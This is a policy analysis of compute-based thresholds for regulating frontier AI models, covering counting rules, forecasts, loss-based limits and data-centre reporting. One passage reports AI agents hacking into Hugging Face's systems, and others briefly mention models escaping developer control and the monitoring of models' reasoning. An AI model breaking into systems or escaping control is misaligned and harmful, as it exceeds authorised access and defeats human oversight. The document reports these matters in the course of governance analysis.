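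Dividing the work this way has a limited benefit. A single buyer can bring the total to at most 1.33 × 10^25 without exceeding the one-third limit. The benefit also exists only if the base model is below the threshold, because the original provider of a larger model already has the duties. If each buyer in a chain could add a third to the compute of the model it received, three buyers could take the 9 × 10^24 model to 2.1 × 10^25. Measuring all modifications together against the first model would prevent this. Most developers would hesitate to give a rival their best base model just to avoid an evaluation, but that concern doesn't apply when the model's parameters are public or the two firms belong to one group.

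### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation gives developers an incentive to split training compute between two models, even within one company. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it to train a student model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos find nothing in the AI Act that addresses this case, so the student appears to count as only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, although much of what it learned came from the larger run.

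When a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, Erben and colleagues would count some of the teacher's compute toward the student's total, but never the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher supplies its full set of probabilities for the next token, the compute used to produce them counts. If the teacher writes ordinary text for the student to learn from, they treat the text as reusable synthetic data, and the compute used to produce it doesn't count. A developer can therefore lower its total by training the student on text instead of probabilities. Erben and colleagues leave out the teacher's training because nobody knows how to divide it up. A teacher may have many students, and there is no way to measure how much of any one student's ability comes from the teacher's compute.

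It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos show results in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. They also cite Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. They conclude from such cases that distillation can reduce compute by a factor of "up to" ten. That figure is best read as the high end, because several of their examples compare model sizes, and a model ten times smaller doesn't necessarily take ten times less compute to train.

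A student model still needs a trained teacher, and if that teacher is above the threshold and on the market, the regulator already knows about it. The difficulty arises when a developer keeps the teacher to itself and sells only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos think the success of this approach would depend on how thoroughly regulators check compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models. New York's 2025 clause would have addressed this by giving the student the teacher's status. Its $5 million minimum was meant to apply to the cost of the student's computing. At $2 an hour for an H100 with 40 percent utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Cheaper students would not have been covered, and the amount of computing $5 million buys grows every year.

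The EU's recital and the JRC proposal differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. The recital includes it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this in the proposal but recommend, for practical reasons, excluding it where other developers could reuse the data. A developer may keep the best of ten generated answers or the best of a hundred, so identical training examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce. An auditor may not be able to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. One public dataset drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute.

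The recital's approach can reward splitting the work between firms. A developer that generates its own data adds that computing to its total, but one that buys the same data may have no figure to add. Excluding the computing used to generate any reusable data treats the two developers alike, but it lets both shift computing from training to data preparation without adding to the count. That omission will grow as models are trained more on each other's output. A regulator could instead count the computing used to generate data only when the developer or its affiliates generated the data for a particular model. This rule would cover the largest in-house efforts but leave some advantage for firms that buy data.

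### Merged models, failed experiments and endless training

Developers can combine several trained models into one by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues would count a shared base model once and then add the separate training of each branch. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 to train each of two specialised versions, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25. Adding the total training compute of both versions would give 1.8 × 10^25, because it would count the base twice.

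The total changes if the developer instead combines the same two versions into a mixture-of-experts model, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs. When the parts are models that have already been trained, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, so this combination counts as 9 × 10^24 operations. They also would not add the versions' compute together if the developer kept them separate and sent each question to the better one. They reason that combining models mostly reuses abilities the parts already have. They concede that the rule could hide compute, since ten models of 10^25 operations each would count as 10^25 rather than 10^26, but they have seen no evidence of developers using it this way. Of all their proposals, this one gives developers the clearest incentive to split compute. Counting the shared base once and adding the rest, as for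 averaged models, would remove that incentive.

Failed experiments are an easier case. A developer tests many ideas at small scale before its main run, and the recital's phrase about activities intended to enhance capabilities could be read broadly enough to cover these tests. Erben and colleagues count only the final run, because a failed experiment contributes knowledge but no parameters. If the rule depends on where the parameters end up, a developer gains little by relabelling useful training as a failed experiment, because that training counts once its parameters are merged into the product.

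Some models have no final run, because their developer keeps training them after release. If a model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP at launch and its developer adds 5 × 10^23 every month, it reaches the EU's threshold after four months, without any single decision that a regulator could identify. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should arise when the developer commits to a training plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. The recital's words "prior to deployment" are hard to apply to such models. If the count stopped at the first release, developers would have an incentive to release early and train later. Applying the words to each new version, and counting all the training that version inherits, avoids this.

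### Computing spent on answers

None of these definitions counts the computing a finished model uses to answer its users. This is reasonable because a developer knows roughly how much training it has planned but can't know before release how many people will use the model or how long they will let it work on a problem. Other companies may also run the model. Erben and colleagues consider decisions about how a model is used downstream of the developer and therefore outside a threshold aimed at developers. They do count inference that forms part of training, such as AlphaGo Zero's searches.

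Leaving inference out of the count gives developers an incentive to replace training compute with more compute per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training this can replace. They start from a "compute-optimal" model, whose size and amount of training data are balanced to get the best performance from a given amount of training compute. Such a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses about 10^11 FLOP each time it runs. If it uses 100 to 1,000 times as much per request, for instance by producing many answers and picking the best, it can match a model with about 100 times the training compute. The gains usually level off after that, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

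These estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and the exchange rate depends on the task. Picking the best of many answers is easiest when a computer can check them, as it can with code.

The extra compute needed to run the model limits this shift mainly for developers whose models are heavily used. On these figures, matching a 10^26 FLOP model with a 10^24 FLOP model saves nearly 10^26 FLOP of training but adds about 10^14 FLOP to each run. The 10^11 FLOP starting figure is close to the compute needed to produce one token, so the saving lasts for about a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A popular chatbot would reach that total quickly, but a company using the model for its own research or for a few valuable tasks might take years. The omission therefore matters most for uses like these, which few outsiders see.

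### What it would cost to close the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a change to the law for each technique they examine. One such technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger network. Their American figures are for Executive Order 14110 but would fit the state laws equally well.

| Technique | Proposed change | Cost or weakness |
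|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one step or several | Someone must keep a running total; small but effective fine-tuning escapes |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students | Regulators must find unreleased teachers; small teams may face heavy duties |
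| Model expansion | Halve the threshold, or cut it to about a fifth to be cautious | Regulators must learn how a developer built the model |
| Heavier inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it | The exchange rate varies by task, and hundreds of models may need watching |

The 15 percent figure has a statistical basis. Pistillo and Villalobos reason that a model's loss varies by about 1 percent by chance, so only an improvement of about 2 percent clearly shows new general ability. In the scaling law they use, loss falls with the 0.15 power of compute, and a 2 percent improvement takes

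0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, an increase of 14.4 percent. They round this up to 15. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, so the rule would leave out the thousands of hobbyists and small companies that adapt public models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 15 percent would cost upwards of $15 million, by their estimate. But they also cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of its pre-training compute, which their rule would ignore. Applied to the case of the two firms, the rule would count the second firm's 3 × 10^24, since that is a third of the original, and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25.

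The burden of the distillation rule depends on how many developers it covers. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 that had trained one above 10^24. Those numbers seemed manageable, but they are now old. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that distillation is cheap and that a team of six developed Orca, so a threshold lowered tenfold could cover far more small teams now than it did then. The lower threshold would also overcorrect whenever distillation saves less than a factor of ten.

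Inference compute is the hardest to add to the count. Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as if it had used 10^26 once it uses enough compute on each answer, which puts it above the EU's threshold. But users can often decide how long a model runs on a problem, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. It would be better to place duties on whoever runs the model at that intensity than to increase the developer's total.

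The four proposals also mix two problems: computing that goes uncounted and computing that is saved. When a firm buys a base model or trains in stages, somebody has already done the computing, and the law only has to add it up. Model expansion mostly reduces the computing needed, by 20 to 76 percent according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and a cumulative rule already counts both the small model and the later training. A lower threshold for this one technique would treat it differently from better data or a better training method, which also save computing. It would also give developers a reason to call the technique something else. Lowering the general threshold as methods improve avoids both drawbacks, but it also covers models whose developers never used the technique.

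## Choosing the number and keeping it current

Better training methods give a regulator a reason to lower its threshold over time. The regulator also has reasons to raise it, because developers train larger models every year, more companies can afford to do so, and people learn to cope with abilities that once looked alarming. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the regulator wants to achieve with it.

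### Aims that pull the number apart

A regulator may want to catch every model above some level of capability, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers need less compute to reach that level each year, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take about 4.4 × 10^23 three years later.

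A regulator that wants to catch only the largest models of the day has to keep raising the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the past decade. At 4.5 times a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 has to reach about 9 × 10^26 after three years to keep pace with the frontier. By then the two aims require thresholds that differ by a factor of about 2,000, so a compromise between them would achieve neither aim.

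The regulator also has limited staff. If it can properly examine 15 models a year and 40 cross the threshold, it has to skim all 40 or choose 15 by some other test, and the threshold no longer works as a filter. Raising the threshold so that only 15 models cross it would fix the workload, but the sixteenth-largest model may be just as dangerous as the fifteenth.

Social adaptation is a better reason to raise the threshold. When a model first learns to find a type of software flaw, attackers can use that ability at once. A few years later, defenders may have used it to patch their systems, so a cheaper model with the same ability does less harm. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the developers with the most compute tend to reach each new capability first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before it spreads.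 This argument applies to harms that society can defend against. Society can't protect people from a new pathogen the way it patches software, so the case for extending regulation to smaller models as they gain a dangerous capability is stronger for biological risks.

Erben and colleagues would use the compute threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because they think improving algorithms make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability with a compute number. The AI Act gives this approach some support, since its heavier rules are aimed at the most advanced models of the day, a group that changes as the frontier advances even though the Act's compute number does not change with it.

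### How many models a threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models and fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because models enter the database some months late. The forecast has four main steps:

1. Total computing for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute (6.3 times) and a separate forecast (3.4 times), which gets three times the weight.
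2. Developers spend 40 percent of the total on training models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other work.
3. The largest run of the year takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training budget.
4. The budget divides among models of different sizes as it did in earlier years. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

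The simulation then draws random models of each size until the budget for that size runs out, and counts those above each threshold.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 165 models in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 81 models in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models each year | 6 to 35 |

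The forecasts look further apart than they are because those for the fixed thresholds are running totals, while the one for the relative threshold is a yearly count. In April 2025, estimates put about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Going from two to 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 means about 21 new models a year on average, which isn't far from the 14 to 16 forecast for the relative threshold. The more important difference is that the number of new models each year keeps rising under a fixed threshold but stays about level under a relative one.

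A simplified version of the calculation shows why. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest is roughly

0.9 / (s × a)

where s is the largest run's share of the year's training budget and a is the average size of the models in the group, as a fraction of the largest. If s is 0.15 and a is 0.4, the answer is 15. The size of the budget has dropped out of the formula, so the count stays level however much the industry spends. It depends instead on how concentrated the industry is. If one developer's run takes half the budget, the count falls to four or five, and if the largest run takes only 5 percent, it rises to 45. The level trend is therefore largely a product of the assumption that concentration stays within its past range.

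Kumar and Manning warn that their counts don't translate directly into the number of models a particular law would cover. The database includes only notable models, so it misses many well below the frontier, and some models are available only in China. The EU may also treat a firm that modifies a model as a provider. Companies might release fewer models above a threshold to avoid the duties, in which case the forecasts would be too high.

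### A threshold tied to the largest run

A relative threshold keeps the workload steady without changes to the law, but it requires a figure for the largest run, which developers often keep secret. It also gives developers less legal certainty. Suppose the rule covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest known run, which used 10^27 FLOP. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP expects the rule to cover its model. Before the run finishes, a rival reports one of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rule no longer covers the first developer's model.

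This kind of rule also gives developers a slight reason to consolidate. If a company puts its compute into a single run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, it raises the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and frees its smaller models from the duties. At $2 an hour for an H100, such a run costs about $7 billion in computing, so nobody would do it just to avoid an evaluation. But a company that wants the large run anyway gets the exemption at no extra cost.

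A regulator can remove most of these problems by setting the threshold on a fixed date each year, using training runs from the year before, and applying it only to runs that start after that date. Models that already have duties would keep them. This is close to a fixed threshold with a scheduled revision, and the difference matters less than whether somebody carries out the revision.

### Who may change it, and how often

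Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission is supposed to update the threshold as technology develops, and can raise or lower it. In October 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

When Erben and colleagues published their study in 2025, about 30 models were already above 10^25, more than the 10 to 20 top models they wanted a threshold to pick out. Only two were above 10^26, so a threshold that met their aim would have been somewhere in between. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered too few models at first and, if the forecasts are roughly right, too many by 2028.

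Erben and colleagues therefore recommend regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups monitoring developments in between. The growth rate is a rough guide to how often to hold reviews. If frontier compute grows 4.5 times a year, a threshold that the regulator revises once a year is out of date by a factor of 4.5 just before each revision. Reviewing twice a year keeps the gap close to a factor of two. Honest estimates of the same run can differ by about that much, so reviewing more often would gain little.

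Frequent revision encourages developers to time training runs and releases around expected changes to the threshold. If a developer has finished a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and expects the threshold to rise in three months, it can delay the release, which is far cheaper than splitting the run. If developers expect the threshold to fall, and the lower one will apply only to later runs, they have a reason to start training early. Tying the duties to the threshold in force when a run begins removes the reason to hold back a finished model, and a short notice period leaves less time to start runs early.

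In California, only the legislature can change the number. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors removed that power to address opposition concerns and substituted a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these reports begin in 2027 and connects them to the possibility that better algorithms will produce riskier models below 10^26. The department must consider technological developments, international standards and the views of interested parties (Governor of California, 2025). It can recommend a new number, but the legislature may not adopt it, since it already narrowed the bill once under pressure.

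Opinions on California's definition of a frontier model were mixed from the start. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the compute and revenue tests for their clear and limited scope but concedes that the definition could be better. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still list which companies to cover among the choices California has to make in implementing the law.

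Events in 2026 added pressure for a wider law. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This doesn't show that 10^26 was the wrong threshold, because a law can also miss an incident by defining "incident" too narrowly.

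On November 18, 2026, California published a review of its AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main recommendations: state standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and deployment, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. If baseline standards apply to every company, the compute threshold would matter less, because developers below it would still have to meet those standards. A cap on self-improvement also wouldn't depend on the size of one training run.

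### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a law to rely on one fixed number. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Since scaling laws don't predict which abilities will appear, nobody can explain why serious risk should begin at 10^26 FLOP and not at a fifth of that. If regulators use compute at all, she recommends that they adjust the threshold relative to the models developers are currently releasing and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

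Heim and Koessler reply, in effect, that a first filter can rely on loose correlations as long as evaluations follow. Erben and colleagues add that alternatives such as test scores and user numbers serve regulators less well before a model's release. These are good arguments against abandoning compute altogether, but weaker ones for a fixed number. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

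Their narrower aim does resolve one of Hooker's examples. If a threshold only has to identify the frontier, it doesn't matter that a small new model beats a large old one, as long as the newest large model beats both. But the narrower aim doesn't address a case raised by the Carnegie Endowment. DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold in 2025, yet American government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak safeguards have little to do with training compute, so changing the threshold would not have helped much.

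Hooker's critique would have much more force if leading developers stopped needing the largest runs for their best models.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

This possibility came up at the end of 2026 in a debate over a federal bill. A Reuters report carried by CNA on October 16 said that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. The draft would require developers to test their frontier models, publish findings and admit independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called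 for federal legislation, and the debate turned to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the proposed 10^25-FLOPs threshold on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said it was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs that leading models use. A rule meant for the most advanced systems would then also cover smaller firms and independent developers. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily, so the law might protect Anthropic and its main rivals from competition.

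At the rental price used above, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million in computing, one of 10^26 about $140 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. Suppose testing and independent evaluation cost $2 million per model. That would add 14 percent to the computing cost of the smallest run, 1.4 percent to the middle one and 0.14 percent to the largest. Sacks is right that a fixed cost weighs more on a smaller developer. But a company that spends $14 million on computing for one run already has substantial funds, and a revenue condition like the one in the state laws could exempt most start-ups from the expensive duties without changing the compute threshold.

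On December 4, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He did not give totals for individual models or an accounting method. He also cited a recent review, apparently California's November 18 report.

If McCandlish is right, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois misses most of the year's models from a leading developer. Under SB 53, a company that trains one model above 10^26 becomes a frontier developer, but it must publish a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so a smaller Claude model would not need one. A relative threshold wouldn't help either. The largest runs are at about 10^27, so a rule that covers everything within a factor of ten of them would also start at 10^26.

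His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the 10^27 figure Sacks used. "Most models" counts a small model the same as a flagship, and a developer may release several small models for each large one. Leading companies may also differ widely in how much compute they use.

How the compute is counted could matter just as much. Anthropic might have counted only the final pre-training run, or also reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Its total is below 10^26 if only pre-training counts, but above it if reinforcement learning is included. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so a figure for pre-training alone would do little to show whether the law covers the model.

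The lack of published compute totals for Anthropic's most capable models makes it hard to choose a number. If those models used about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover them and exempt many of the smaller developers Sacks is worried about. If they used 2 × 10^25, only a threshold close to Anthropic's proposal would cover them. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a total for each model and describing what it counted. Both sides also have interests in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with the smaller firms its proposal would cover and Sacks invests in technology companies.

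### Limiting loss instead of compute

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on a different measure, pre-training loss. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels until they can monitor their models better. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* quotes him as calling for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea.

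Loss and perplexity express the same thing on different scales. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better on both scales.

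Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives figures from OpenAI's own evaluation data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. A model at about 0.76 began answering open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. To go beyond that limit, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

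A limit on loss has several advantages over a limit on compute. It needs no adjustment when algorithms improve, because a model with a loss of 0.70 is treated the same even if it took a tenth of the compute to train. Splitting training between sites, stages or companies doesn't help a developer avoid the limit, since the finished model predicts text equally well. Developers can also plan for it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Tenobrus, who works at the evaluation group METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considered perplexity much better than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and largely agrees that the measure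 is useful.

Comparing the numbers between companies is harder because a token can be a short piece of a word or a whole word, depending on the developer. If one model splits a passage into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, its total loss is 240. Another model that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 250 tokens has an average loss of 0.96. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, but not the effect of the training data. A model trained on more computer code will do better on a test made of code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tested its models on a snapshot of its own code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify results on that private code. They could check results on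 a public test, but its text could end up in the training data.

Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder and the lead author of the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied that a limit on pre-training loss could push work into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own figures support him. Mowshowitz observes that they show little difference in pre-training loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's loss, they could still have made most of that progress. The evidence is less reliable because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and had little test data.

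Pachocki thinks later training mainly brings out what pre-training has put into a model. If so, a limit on loss also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, though perhaps at a level far above current models. He accepts that loss doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so he also mentions other measurements in his proposal. Pre-training has also become more important again. OpenAI's pre-training loss fell steeply in 2026, after *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had cited growing evidence that pre-training might be reaching its limits. A limit on loss would therefore restrict more today than it would have in 2024.

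The amount of compute needed to shift work into reinforcement learning is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training stages differ in how much capability they yield for the same compute, with reasoning training as the most important example. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a much lower assessment of reinforcement learning's efficiency. Both could be right if early gains take little compute and later ones take a lot. Then a developer that reached the loss limit would need much more compute to go much further, and a threshold on total training compute would detect it. A rule that used both loss and total training compute would cover more than a rule that used either alone.

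Such a rule would have to say when to measure the loss. Fine-tuning a model for conversation usually makes it worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its loss, so a model that had crossed the limit could appear not to have. Using the lowest loss reached at any point in training would prevent this.

OpenAI's leaders followed up with a broader proposal that would require companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed limit. InfoCom reports that they left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Developers would have much more at stake than under the state laws, because the limit would hold back a more capable model, possibly for years, so they would have a much stronger reason to look for progress that the measure doesn't count.

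### Runs sized to stay below a threshold

It is unclear whether any developer has sized a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Kumar and Manning raise the possibility that rules discourage models above the threshold, but they don't test it. McCandlish's statement isn't evidence of such avoidance either, because small models are cheaper to run, which is reason enough to train many of them. Anthropic would also gain little from staying below 10^26 while asking Congress for a threshold of 10^25.

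A statistical test like the French one would need far more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 15 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. If these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only four or five will fall between the 10^26 threshold and 2 × 10^26, and about as many between 5 × 10^25 and the threshold. If two developers stopped just short of the threshold, the counts would change to about three above and six or seven below, a difference that could easily occur by chance. Outside estimates of training compute are also often wrong by enough to move a model from one group to the other.

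A regulator would learn more from the history of one training run. If a developer's first plan called for 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the final plan for 9.8 × 10^25, internal messages might show whether the developer reduced the size because of money, a shortage of chips or the law.

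## Counting clusters and data centres

A developer's internal messages are useful only to a regulator that already knows about the training run. Hardware is easier to find than a training run, because a large data centre draws as much power as a town and stays in one place. Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above its size threshold to report the cluster's location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

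### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

The order, as published in the Federal Register (2023), set three conditions for a cluster:

1. The machines are in a single data centre.
2. Data centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them.
3. They have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A group of machines had to meet all three, so its owner could stay outside the rule by failing any one of them.

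The order did not define a data centre, which could mean a building, a fenced campus or everything on one power supply. It was clearer about connection, requiring the machines to be "transitively connected", which means that if machine A links to B and B links to C, all three belong to the same set. Without the word "transitively", few large clusters would qualify, because hardly any machine in them has a direct link to all the others. The order did not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s applied to each link or to all the links together.

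Theoretical capacity is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed. At the H100's 16-bit rating, reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 chips. But the rating doubles for 8-bit numbers and doubles again with sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero. With both, about 25,000 H100s reach the threshold. The order didn't specify the number format or whether sparsity counted, so the owner of 40,000 H100s could not tell from the text whether it had to report.

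American developers had to report if they crossed either the cluster threshold or the model threshold. The order's planned rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies combined the two. Until the Commerce Secretary chose other conditions, a cloud company would have to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met all three conditions. Read literally, this left out a run of any size that a customer divided between two data centres. The rule would therefore have rewarded splitting, even though it was the one part of the order meant to reveal what foreign developers were doing.

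### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent reporting rule that revised several parts of the definition of a cluster (Federal Register, 2024).

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
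| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| A multiplication plus an addition | Not specified | Two operations |

Companies would have reported every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

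Dropping the location condition would have widened the test to include clusters spread over several buildings, but the other changes would have narrowed it. Machines connected at 200 Gbit/s would no longer have formed a cluster, and excluding sparsity would have doubled the minimum number of chips needed to reach the threshold. The proposal still didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could have meant about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 51,000 at 8 bits.

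The only reason the bureau gave was that it expected to update the technical conditions as technology advanced. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted the higher network speed but did not explain it. A plausible reason is that 100 Gbit/s links had become common in ordinary data centres, while new AI clusters often used 400 Gbit/s, so the higher figure would have separated the two better. Dropping the location condition also made sense once the largest developers were looking for ways to train across several sites.

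The bureau's explanation referred to "networking", but the regulation kept the order's phrase "data center networking". A company could therefore have argued that a cable between two cities was not data centre networking. If accepted, that argument would have restored much of the location condition.

The bureau accepted comments until October 11, 2024, and had issued no final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The bureau had surveyed companies once, in January 2024, but the quarterly reports never began.

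A later White House order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (July 2025), measures data centres by electricity instead, covering facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. The order is meant to speed up construction, so crossing the threshold brings a benefit. A company planning two 60-megawatt buildings therefore has a reason to present them as one facility, whereas under a reporting rule it would prefer to call them two. Power is easier to check than network speed because the utility meters it. But newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a fixed number of megawatts covers more computing every year.

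### How a limit on speed relates to a training total

The table shows how long clusters of different speeds need to reach three training totals at 40 percent utilisation.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (about 101,000 H100s) | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

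A cluster at the order's threshold could therefore finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. One with 90,000 H100s, too few to require a report at the 16-bit rating, would need only three or four days longer. The order had a separate threshold for the run itself, so this gap was not a serious flaw. The cluster report gave the government a way to check what developers declared. In a year, a cluster at the threshold can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a dozen such runs, so the government could ask an owner that declared no large run how it had used the chips. Often they would have been used for inference or work for other customers.

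The bottom of the table matters less for treaties than the top. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and leave only sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The unmonitored sets have to be small enough that a banned run on one would be impractically slow.

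Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their times are shorter than the 18 days and five years in the table because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50 percent utilisation, which adds another quarter. Their assumptions suit a treaty better, because its limit has to hold against someone who uses the chips well. Two years is still a long time to run a secret project, but it is much less reassuring than five.

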